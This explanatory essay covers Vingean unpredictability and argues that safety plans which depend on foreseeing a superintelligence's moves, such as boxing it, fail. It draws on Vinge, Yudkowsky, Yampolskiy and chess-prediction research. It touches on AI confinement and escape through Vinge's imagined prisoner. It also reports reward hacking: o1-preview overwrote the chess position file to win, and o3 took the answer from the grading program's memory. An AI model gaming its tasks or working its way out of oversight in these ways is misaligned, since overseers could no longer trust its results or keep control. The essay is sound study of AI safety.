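# Vingean unpredictability and the case against trying to outwit a superintelligence

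## What is Vingean unpredictability, and what argument was built on it?

Vingean unpredictability is an observer's inability to predict exactly what an agent will do because the agent is smarter than the observer in the relevant domain. Chess is the usual example. A club player facing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, cannot predict Kasparov's exact moves but can be almost sure of losing. The term is named after Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science-fiction writer who, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, was also professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000.

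The idea reached AI safety mainly through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who from about 2001 used the name Friendly AI for an AI designed to have goals that are good for people. He and other early writers on Friendly AI thought it was hopeless to guard against a very capable machine by working out in advance what it might try and blocking each attempt. Vingean unpredictability was one of the reasons they gave.

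The argument uses "agent" and "goal" in a narrow sense. An agent is anything that chooses its actions by the consequences it expects of them, and its goal is the ranking of outcomes it uses to choose. Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated Kasparov, is an agent in this sense, and its goal is to win chess games. This does not imply that it has feelings or awareness. A superintelligence is an agent much better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess but useless at everything else, so it was not a superintelligence. Its moves were still unpredictable in Vinge's sense, which requires superiority only in the domain concerned.

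### Vinge's problem as a novelist

In 1962, during his last year of high school, Vinge wanted to write a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. As he recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), the plot included preliminary experiments on chimpanzees, and his younger sister found it dull except for that part. So he wrote the chimpanzee story first and put off "the important story, the one with a human hero". John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", and the magazine published it in 1966. Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whose mind surgeons have raised to about the human level and who has access to the files of the United States government. A reader can follow Norman easily because he is no smarter than the reader, though he knows far more.

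Vinge never wrote the story about the human hero, but he once tried something similar. Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge had thought he was extrapolating technology in a straightforward way, but instead found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He concluded that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than their own faces this problem, and that it will also arise in real history once such intelligences exist. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page in an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, reproduces Vinge's account from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987).

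Campbell's objection has force because a story has to tell how the amplified hero outwits the army, not just assert that he does. The author must come up with the method himself, so a person of his intelligence could think of it. He can partly get around this by spending a month on a decision that the hero makes in a second, but that produces only a very fast human, which is less than Vinge was after.

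Vinge restated the problem many times over the next decades, in versions that differ a good deal in strength, so the wording matters. The earliest quotation under *Singularity* in the online *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* comes from a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In it, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, and predicted that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". As a writer, he also complained that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

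The best-known version is a paper Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the Singularity as the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and described science-fiction writers as facing "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He distinguished weak superhumanity, which is a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed, from strong superhumanity, which is a better kind of mind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which could run for a thousand years at any speed without arriving at a human insight. Yet he evidently did not regard the wall as completely opaque, because he then wrote several pages about life beyond it, including the possibility that humans would go extinct and the niches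 in which minds of human ability might survive.

Vinge made his strongest statement in a conversation with the journalist Kevin Kelly in about 1995, which Kelly later republished as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010). He called his vision "very narrow": if people ever make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human will soon follow, and the human era will end. In the passage that Elon University quotes, he chose the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

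Three years later Vinge made a much milder claim. The economist Robin Hanson wanted a proper critical examination of the singularity concept. He recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did, and Vinge answered them before an open debate on the Extropians email list in September 1998. In the posts that Hanson selected (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge reduced his position to saying that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He added that he liked to speculate about the world afterwards, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so", and then ranked several scenarios by likelihood. Hanson gave up at this point because he had hoped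 for a claim specific enough to criticise, and Vinge now seemed to him to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, had already attacked the analogy behind the stronger version, on which humans would understand posthumans as little as insects understand humans. He observed that insects do predict people in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly flees from anything large, including people with nets, so its instinct contains a small, successful model of human behaviour. Lice and cockroaches have benefited even more from humans. Finney expected that humans could likewise draw some simple conclusions about minds far beyond their own. Vinge's 1998 wording allows for this, unlike the phrase "completely unknowable".

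### The core claim and the strong claim

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these versions into three schools in a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. The school of accelerating change, whose chief advocate is Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological progress feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The school of the intelligence explosion, in which Yudkowsky placed himself and the British mathematician I. J. Good, holds that minds that can improve minds create a positive feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop will run away to superintelligence very quickly.

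The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that human brains have produced all technology so far, but technology will soon improve on human intelligence itself, and the result will be stranger than most science fiction and different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". The argument is that you must be at least as smart as such an intelligence to know what it would do, just as you must play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move.

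Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the schools together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Extending the growth curve of computing power to the year 2099 means forecasting the work of minds smarter than the forecaster, which the strong claim of the event horizon school rules out. That claim also rules out forecasting that such minds will rapidly improve themselves, which is the strong claim of Yudkowsky's own school.

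He therefore had reason to look closely at the inference from being unable to predict Deep Blue's moves to being unable to predict the entire future, which is weak. The part about chess moves is Vinge's Principle, the rule that if you could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do, you would be that smart yourself. The principle applies to an agent's actions, not to their results. As Arbital puts it, Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it better than themselves, but they still knew that it would try to win. The page explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had criticised Vinge on similar grounds in 1998. The claim that the entire future is unpredictable fairly reflects what Vinge told Kelly, but not what he wrote to the Extropians. In the sense that matters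 for AI safety, Vingean unpredictability means only that we cannot predict a smarter agent's exact actions.

### Can a machine outplay its designer?

The related question of whether a machine can outplay its designer is older than Vinge's stories. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) contains the remark that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), asked the question in the title of a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?". His reasoning, as summarised in a commentary on Ashby (1956), was that generating possible moves is easy and selecting the right one is hard, so a designer who has a machine do the selecting can get more intelligence from it than he has himself. Wiener (1960), in *Some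 Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave a working example, an IBM checkers program that learned from its own games. After some hours of learning it could beat its programmer, using tactics he might not have foreseen. The programmer, Arthur Samuel, replied in *Science* the same year. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in"; any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Good (1962) thought the cliché that a computer does only what people program it to do had "begun to wear thin" now that computers played draughts and proved elementary theorems. But Samuel and Wiener were to some extent addressing different questions, since Samuel was writing about where the program's goal came from and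 Wiener about its moves. A programmer can supply the goal and still lose to a move he did not foresee.

### Other things that people call unpredictable

Arbital uses a thought experiment to distinguish Vingean unpredictability from randomness. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal option. If there are twenty options and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each of them 5%. Now suppose a second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the probabilities you wrote down. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do far better against RandomBlue.

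When Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has found something better than the best move you could see, and your hopes of winning fall. The same surprise from RandomBlue raises your hopes, because you conclude that it has randomly drawn a bad move.

Chaotic systems are hard to predict because their starting state can't be measured precisely enough. If a double pendulum is released twice from positions that differ by less than the eye can detect, the two swings soon look nothing alike. Even an observer who knows the equations perfectly would need a more precise measurement of the start, which greater intelligence would not provide. In chess, the weaker player can see the whole board but can't work out what follows from it. The pendulum also has no goal that its unpredictable motion could help or hinder.

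Opaque code and Vingean unpredictability can occur separately. Wiener warned that automatic programming takes away the designer's understanding of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions, and this is true of today's neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Nobody can understand a digit-recognising network by reading its numbers, but anyone can predict its answer by looking at the handwritten digit. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, understood how it searched and evaluated positions but could not foresee its moves.

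Undecidability, finally, limits every predictor, however intelligent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for all programs and all inputs, whether a program will eventually stop. Deep Blue, by contrast, chooses its next move by a finite calculation, so a second computer could predict the move by running the same program on the same position for the same time. Vingean unpredictability therefore depends on the observer as well as the agent, and it disappears when the observer becomes good enough.

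Vingean unpredictability also disappears when the domain is small enough. In noughts and crosses an ordinary adult already knows the best play, so no opponent can surprise him with a better one. A rich domain, by contrast, has too many possible strategies for a given observer to list or rule out.

### The argument in four steps

The case against trying to outwit a superintelligence can now be set out as follows.

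1. People cannot foresee the moves of an agent that is smarter than they are.
2. They can foresee that it will succeed.
3. Some safety plans work only if their authors have foreseen its moves.
4. Those plans therefore fail.

Step 1 is the claim that an observer cannot foresee the particular actions an agent will take (move prediction). It rests on Vinge's Principle and holds only in rich domains. Step 2 is the claim that an observer can foresee the result without foreseeing the actions that lead to it (outcome prediction). It depends on the observer knowing something about the agent's goal and on the agent being strong enough, in the situation it actually faces, to reach it.

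A "plan to outwit", as described in step 3, is a safety plan that works only if its designers have foreseen the strategies the AI would use against it. For example, the builders of a prison for an AI might list the escape routes they can think of and close each one. The word "some" limits the conclusion in step 4 to plans of this kind.

The argument needs step 2, even though step 4 seems to follow from steps 1 and 3 alone. Without step 2, the builders of the prison would know only that they can't predict what their prisoner will do, and it might do nothing dangerous. Step 2 gives them reason to expect that, if the prisoner wants to get out, it will find the route they missed. There is also a gap between steps 1 and 3. According to step 1, the builders can't single out the move in advance, but their plan only requires the move to be somewhere on their list. In noughts and crosses they could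 list every possible move, so the argument needs a domain so rich that no list is long enough.

Vinge had made nearly the same argument in 1993. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines, by physical barriers or by rules, and then safely examine and use their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, he wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. The reader can accept this conclusion even though Vinge did not say what the advice would be. The prisoner's only advantage is speed, which makes this a case of weak superhumanity.

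Vinge objected to confining a machine by rules because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous machine. This objection would hold even if the machine's every move were predictable.

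## Why can a weaker mind not predict a stronger one's moves?

The usual answer is that a weaker mind able to predict all of a stronger one's moves could play just as well by copying them. If a club player could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, he could play those moves himself against any opponent and do as well as Deep Blue. His results are far worse, so he cannot predict all of its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this rule only to domains too complicated for perfect play, and only to predictions made "without machine aid".

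### What the copying argument rules out

Suppose the stronger player makes move S(x) in position x, and the weaker player predicts move P(x). If P(x) = S(x) in every position, the weaker player could match the stronger player's results by always playing P(x). The weaker player gets worse results, so P(x) and S(x) must differ in at least one position. Replacing a move with an equally good one doesn't change the results, so in at least one of those positions P(x) must be a worse move than S(x).

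The argument proves only that the weaker player gets some positions wrong, not how many or which ones. He may be right nine times out of ten, or hardly ever.

The copying argument also assumes that anyone who knows a move can make it, which is true in chess but not in many other activities. A spectator may know that a tennis champion will serve to the far corner without being able to serve there himself. A shopkeeper may know that a rival chain will buy up the whole street without having the money to do it first. In such cases, someone can predict perfectly and still do worse. The argument is strongest where the stronger party's advantage comes entirely from choosing better moves.

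Anyone who gets better at predicting strong play should also become a stronger player. According to *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on chess-playing neural networks, Ruoss and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can reach grandmaster strength without looking ahead if it is trained on the judgements of a much stronger program.

### How far a good guess goes

Suppose a game lasts forty moves a side and a predictor has an independent 90% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves. His chance of guessing all forty is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%. If he is right only half the time, his chance of guessing all forty falls to about one in a trillion. For comparison, a chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so a blind guess is right about one time in 35.

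| Chance of being right on each move | Chance of being right on all 40 | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 4 |
| 50% | about 1 in a trillion | 20 |
| 1 in 35 (blind guess) | about 1 in 10^62 | 39 |

Players follow plans, so real guesses are not independent and the figures are only rough. Still, they show that someone who guesses 90% of the moves correctly can know a great deal about a game without being able to predict all of it. Even someone who is right half the time does about seventeen times better on each move than blind guessing.

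A weaker player could predict most of Deep Blue's moves and still play much worse than it does. If he predicted 90% of its moves correctly and played his predictions, he would depart from its choices about four times a game, and a single departure can lose a piece. So his much weaker play is little evidence of how many of its moves he can foresee.

People trying to confine a superintelligence need only a list of possible moves that includes the one it makes, but even that is hard. For a chess player's shortlists to include all forty of a stronger opponent's moves in half of all games, each shortlist has to include the move played about 98.3% of the time.

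### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the copying argument into a general impossibility claim. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he defined unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, even if we know its final goals. He offered a four-step proof by contradiction.

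1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then he can make the same decisions himself.
3. That makes him as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.

He concluded that the supposition is false. The same proof appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

What the proof shows depends on what "accurately" means in step 1. If it means that the person predicts every decision correctly, the proof shows only that he will get at least one wrong. If it means that he predicts most of them correctly, step 2 gives him only most of the superintelligence's decisions, and step 3 no longer follows, as the chess player with the 90% hit rate illustrates. Yampolskiy evidently intended the first reading. The journal version of his paper, which *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists among its references,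 has "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent" in its title, and in the 2019 paper he allowed that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

Step 3 also has a gap. If a superintelligence gave its clerk a list each morning of every decision it would make that day, the clerk could predict all of its decisions and make the same ones, but he would be no smarter than before. The proof therefore needs the predictions to come from the person's own reasoning. Yampolskiy did not state this condition, which corresponds to Arbital's phrase about machine aid. With the condition added, the step holds, but it is then nearly true by definition, because "as smart as" means little more than "able to choose as well as".

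The repaired proof gives the same modest result as the copying argument. Yampolskiy drew a much larger conclusion from it, that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That conclusion requires the further premise that a machine is completely safe only if people can predict its every action. A pocket calculator is a counterexample, because it is harmless even though its owner can't predict the product of two long numbers.

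He also suggested a testable rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. If so, equals should hardly surprise each other, and a large gap in ability should make prediction nearly hopeless.

### How often weaker players find the stronger move

Chess provides the best test, partly because accusations of computer cheating disrupted the 2006 world championship match between Veselin Topalov and Vladimir Kramnik. The accusations led Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master of chess, to measure how often players choose the move that a chess program prefers, as he recalled in *Chess Research and Public Interests* (Regan, 2026). This way of detecting cheats assumes that the copying argument is right. A player who agrees with a strong program far more often than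 others at his level has probably got his moves from one.

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) collected tournament games between players with nearly equal Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, at every hundred points from 1600 to 2700. They had the chess program Rybka 3 evaluate up to fifty moves per position in more than 6,000 games, leaving out the first eight turns and any position in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. They estimated the program's own rating at about 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they used.

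In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated 2700 chose the move that the chess program Rybka ranked first in 56.3% of positions, compared with 48.3% for players rated 2200 and 42.9% for players rated 1600. So a 1600-rated player who assumed that Rybka would choose the same move as him would be right about 43% of the time.

Yampolskiy's rule of thumb doesn't fit either end of the scale. Players as strong as the program still chose a different move more than four times in ten, so considerable surprise remains even with no gap in ability. A gap of 1,100 rating points separates a decent club player from one of the world's best grandmasters, and the club player would almost never beat the grandmaster. Yet that gap lowered agreement with the program by only about thirteen percentage points.

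The explanation lies mostly in positions where several moves are about equally good. Regan and Haworth built this into a model of how a player of a given strength chooses. Let δ be the amount by which a move is worse than the best one, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is far ahead. Each move receives a weight

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

where s describes how finely the player can tell good moves from slightly worse ones (smaller is better) and c describes how consistently he avoids the worse ones. The best move has δ = 0 and so y = 1. If p₀ is the probability that he plays the best move, the probability of any other move is p₀ to the power of 1/y, and all the probabilities must add up to 1.

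For players rated about 2500, s is roughly 0.1 and c roughly 0.5. Suppose such a player has four moves, and the last three are worse than the best by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 of a pawn. The model gives the player a 65% chance of playing the best move, 31% for the next, 4% for the third and about one in 6,000 for the last. If five moves tie for best and the rest are much worse, each of the five gets about 20%, and an observer can't predict which one the player will choose, however good the observer is at chess.

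These figures come from games between people, which limits their use as forecasts of a machine. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that programs playing each other reach positions with more reasonable moves to choose from than people do. From the same model they projected that a 2500-rated player would pick Rybka's first choice in 48% to 50% of positions from computer games, against about 55% in games by teams of humans and computers. These are projections, not counts, but they suggest that a strong machine playing on its own will be somewhat harder to predict than the human games imply.

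*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) examined the opposite problem, whether strong chess programs can predict weak players. The test used nine sets of about 500,000 positions from online games, one for each hundred-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time, depending on how deeply it searched. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, matched it at most 46% of the time. The researchers' own program, Maia, which learned from 12 million human games per band and did not look ahead, matched it 46% to 52% of the time. Being much better at chess than someone is therefore not enough to predict their moves, and even a program built to predict them misses about half.

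McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared the programs with one another, which directly measures how well weaker programs predict a stronger one. The Maia version that imitates players rated 1100 chose the same move as the strongest version of Leela in 57% of positions, and the version that imitates players rated 1900 did so in 63%. Stockfish, another very strong program, matched that version of Leela in only 47% of positions at the greatest depth they tried, so the imitators of amateurs predicted a superhuman program better than Stockfish did.

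A single amateur might not do as well as Maia, because Maia gives the move that players at a certain level choose most often, which filters out individuals' odd blunders. Its neural network also has the same general design as Leela's, which may give the two a similar style. All the positions come from amateur games, where the best move is often as obvious as recapturing a piece. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to treat the hit rate as a simple measure of the difference in ability.

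Maia's successors also predict human moves. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced Maia's nine separate versions with a single model trained on 169 million games. The model takes both players' ratings as input, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) reports that these are sorted into eleven bands. *UniMaia* (2026) lets a user steer the style of play by describing it in words. Researchers judge such programs mainly by move-matching accuracy, which *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) defines as the fraction of the time that a system correctly predicts a human's move. That paper's program, Allie, predicted people better than earlier programs did. Its developers then added a search that takes longer over positions where people think longer. In the paper's conference version, Allie's strength came within 49 rating points, on average, of opponents rated from 1000 to 2600.

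All of this progress concerns machines that forecast people. A person could use a similar program to forecast another machine, but the principle doesn't cover predictions made with machine help.

### Running the program, and having more time

A reader commenting on Arbital's page raised the awkward question of whether someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all its computations by hand.

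A weaker mind could in principle predict a stronger one's moves, but it would take far too long. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, recalled a 1990 forecast by Feng-hsiung Hsu, later one of Deep Blue's creators, and his colleagues. They expected a machine that examined a billion positions a second to reach a rating of 3400. At three minutes a move, such a machine would examine 180 billion positions per move. A clerk who needed one minute for each position would take about 340,000 years to predict a single move.

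The clerk does not refute the copying argument, since anyone who had 340,000 years for each move could also play as well as the machine, even without understanding chess. His case clarifies the word "smart" in Vinge's Principle, which has to mean what the observer can work out for himself in the time he has.

Running the same program on a second computer saves time, but it predicts the original's behavior perfectly only if both receive the same inputs. A program that acts in the wider world will respond to events that have not happened yet, so a test run shows only what it did in the test.

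More time also helps a slower mind that thinks along the same lines. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared Stockfish with itself at different search depths, counted in single moves by either side. When it looked one move ahead, it made the same choice as it did at fifteen moves in 45% of positions. Agreement rose to 63% at nine moves ahead and 69% at eleven. These versions have the same chess knowledge and differ only in how far they look, so the numbers give some idea of what an observer gains from extra thinking time. An observer only four moves short still disagrees in about three positions in ten. Extra time might help much less against Vinge's strong superhumanity, which is a better kind of mind.

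### Rich domains and simple ones

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses a broader term for this difficulty, calling an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. The classic reason is that the agent is smarter than they are, but the domain also matters. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, because the novice can't imagine everything it might play. It is easily containable outside the game, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and upset the board.

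Even in noughts and crosses, a player can't always predict an opponent's exact move. All nine opening squares lead to a draw with best play, so the opponent could pick any of them. This does no harm, because a player who knows the best play has an answer to each one.

Parts of a rich game can also be simple. When a player has only one way to save his queen, his next move is nearly as predictable as a move in noughts and crosses. Regan starts from the principle that the wider the gap in value between the best move and any other, the more likely a strong human is to find the best move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg likewise found that every program they tested predicted human moves better as the gap grew.

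Yudkowsky also warned against treating any domain as simple. A machine playing noughts and crosses is a physical object. If it could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would have options beyond choosing one of the nine squares.

### Recognising a move that one could not have found

Many problems are easier to check than to solve. Confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a moment, but finding the two factors from the product alone takes much longer. A person might therefore see that a strategy works as soon as he is shown it, even though he would never have thought of it.

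If a chess player could always recognise the best move on sight, he could go through the legal moves, pick it out and play it, and he would be as strong as the best player. A weaker player therefore can't perfectly recognise the best move, just as he can't perfectly predict it, unless he gets extra help, such as seeing the moves that follow or hearing from a trusted source that the move is good. Outside chess, there are usually too many options to list, so a person can be good at recognising solutions but poor at finding them.

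An agent that knows facts we don't can also form plans that we wouldn't recognise as successful in advance. Yudkowsky calls this strong cognitive uncontainability, and his example is an air conditioner. People in the eleventh century would have understood that running cold river water over a house's surfaces could cool it, but they wouldn't have understood a sketch of an air conditioner without an explanation or a demonstration, because they didn't know the facts that make it work.

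A famous move by the Go program AlphaGo falls somewhere between these cases. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game completely surprised Lee and the commentators, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand.

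That figure is a forecast of human play, because it came from the network in AlphaGo that had learned from human games which moves people tend to make. AlphaGo played the move anyway because its search rated it highly. Anyone who had used the same network to predict AlphaGo's move would have been badly wrong here. But people remember move 37 because it was exceptional, so it shows that large surprises happen, not how often they do.

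Schut and her colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, then asked whether human experts could learn to find such moves. They worked with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps solve a task, and searched for concepts as directions in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes about a position. For each concept, they looked for the sparsest direction that met their conditions. In many cases, this direction separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected.

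They then kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and only if another AI system without the concept could learn it from examples. They turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four top grandmasters. In one of the example positions, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

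After studying AlphaZero's moves in the puzzles, all four grandmasters found its choices more often in positions with the same concepts. This is good evidence that the best human players can learn some superhuman moves from examples, but weaker evidence about superhuman play in general. The study had only four participants, it measured their improvement against their own earlier scores, and its second filter had already removed any concept that was too hard for another system to learn. The grandmasters also learned by studying AlphaZero's answers, which they couldn't do when predicting a move it hadn't made yet.

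### Surprises from machines that are not smarter

The copying argument explains why a smarter agent will surprise us, but an agent that surprises us is not necessarily smarter. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI might be less competent than a human overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches a part of a rich domain that humans find difficult to search. He thought most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things were of this kind. Yampolskiy refers readers to a 2018 survey of unexpected results from evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a design and keep whatever scores best, without understanding the task.

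In reward hacking, a common form of this, a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In February 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, described an experiment in which it told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. In some runs OpenAI's o1-preview stopped playing normally and overwrote the file that stored the position, giving itself a winning one. In effect it upset the board, which Yudkowsky's novice had been sure the chess program would not do.

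In June of the same year METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported a similar trick by OpenAI's o3. The model's task was to make a piece of code run faster. It instead searched the grading program's memory, found the correct answer and submitted it.

Neither trick is hard to understand, and a programmer could have blocked both with ordinary precautions. The designers missed them because they were thinking about chess and fast code, while the models were free to use everything on the computer. Step 1 of the four-step argument, that people cannot foresee the machine's moves, therefore applies to some machines no smarter than their builders. But this does not mean that step 2, that people can foresee the machine's success, applies to them too. Palisade's researchers could not have named the trick in advance, but they also had no reason to expect o1-preview to win, and it lost most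 of its games.

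## How can the outcome be predictable when the moves are not?

A strong player chooses moves for the result they lead to, so someone who knows what result the player wants, and that the player is good enough to get it, can predict the result without predicting the moves. A club player knows both things about Kasparov, so he can reasonably expect to be surprised by Kasparov's moves and to lose. This kind of prediction wasn't possible for o1-preview because nobody knew these things about it.

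### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky gave the standard account of this in two blog posts from October 2008. In the first, *Expected Creative Surprises* (24 October), he described himself as a very weak chess player, with about two games a year, and asked what he could still predict if he played Kasparov. He could predict a little about the moves. Kasparov is more likely to open with the pawn in front of his king than with the pawn in front of his king's knight, and he won't make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn. He probably won't let Yudkowsky take his queen for nothing, but that prediction is riskier, because strong players sometimes give up a queen for reasons a weak player can't see. Yudkowsky could be much more confident about the result. If Kasparov plays Black, the game will end in a position that is a win for Black.

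The second post, *Belief in Intelligence*, asked whether a belief like "Kasparov is a very good player" has any content if it doesn't tell you his moves. Yudkowsky imagined Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. In any position, Yudkowsky can only look for the best move using his own meagre knowledge, so he would predict the same move for either player. Yet he believes that Kasparov is the better player. This belief has content because it predicts that Kasparov will win, rather than draw or lose to Mr. G, and the game can prove it wrong. The better he thinks Kasparov is than Mr. G, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win.

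In his other example, a friend drives you to the airport in a city whose streets you don't know. At each junction, you can't tell whether he will turn left, turn right or go straight. But even before getting into the car, you can predict that you will arrive at the airport. If the route has thirty junctions with three choices at each, there are about 200 trillion possible sequences of turns, and nearly all of them end somewhere else.

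Yudkowsky thought this was a remarkable way to predict anything. People usually predict a physical system, such as the planets, by starting from its present state and working forward. Sometimes a shortcut lets them skip the intermediate steps. If a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over every minute, you can work out that it will be heads up after a hundred minutes without following each step. But the same shortcut also gives the coin's state after 37 minutes. What you know about your friend lets you predict where the journey will end but none of the turns along the way, and you don't even need to know where the journey starts.

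You do need to know that the driver wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to follow it. You can know that he knows the city without knowing anything about the city yourself.

However, the friend needn't be smarter than his passenger. He just knows the streets, and a passenger with a map could predict most of the turns. The airport example therefore shows that we can predict an outcome without predicting the moves, but it doesn't require the gap in ability that makes a stronger chess player's moves hard to predict.

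### Pinballs and thermostats

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that there was anything remarkable about predicting an outcome without predicting the moves. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everybody knows that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent.

One reader replied that water doesn't flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. A chess player does the equivalent whenever he gives up a piece to win the game. Another reader noted that if the hole were raised or blocked, the ball would come to rest somewhere else, whereas a driver who finds a road closed takes another road.

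The most useful reply was that you can't predict who wins just from the chances you assign to each of Kasparov's moves. You also have to know that he is trying to win. With the ball, knowing the chances of it going left or right at every bumper is enough to work out that it reaches the bottom.

Another reader, who thought Yudkowsky needed to learn control theory, gave the example of a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room for months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He saw nothing mysterious in this, since the thermostat responds to the difference between the actual and set temperatures, so its actions vary while the temperature stays the same. A driver or a chess player does something similar on a larger scale.

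This explanation of how we predict outcomes is a good one, and it applies even to systems without intelligence. A thermostat is simple enough to understand in five minutes, but we can't predict when it will turn on the heating because we can't predict the weather. We can still predict the room's temperature. In chess, the stronger player's moves are unpredictable because of his greater skill. If a weaker player's forecast of the next move already uses everything he knows about chess, how can he also know who will win?

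### Why the same forecast gives opposite results

Arbital makes the question precise with RandomBlue, a player that draws its moves at random from your own forecast of Deep Blue's moves. You forecast the same moves for both opponents but expect to beat only RandomBlue. Yudkowsky used an earlier version in 2008, in which a computer chose each move with the probability he would give to Kasparov choosing it. He expected to beat this computer easily because it would know no more chess than he did and, unlike him, would play the best move he could see only some of the time.

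A simplified game shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each position has 20 legal moves, exactly one of them is good, and you have no idea which. Deep Blue always finds the good move and plays it. RandomBlue picks a move at random, so it plays the good one 1 time in 20. If the game lasts five such moves, Deep Blue gets all five right, while RandomBlue does so about once in 3.2 million games. Yet in every position, the best forecast you could make for either opponent was 5% for each move.

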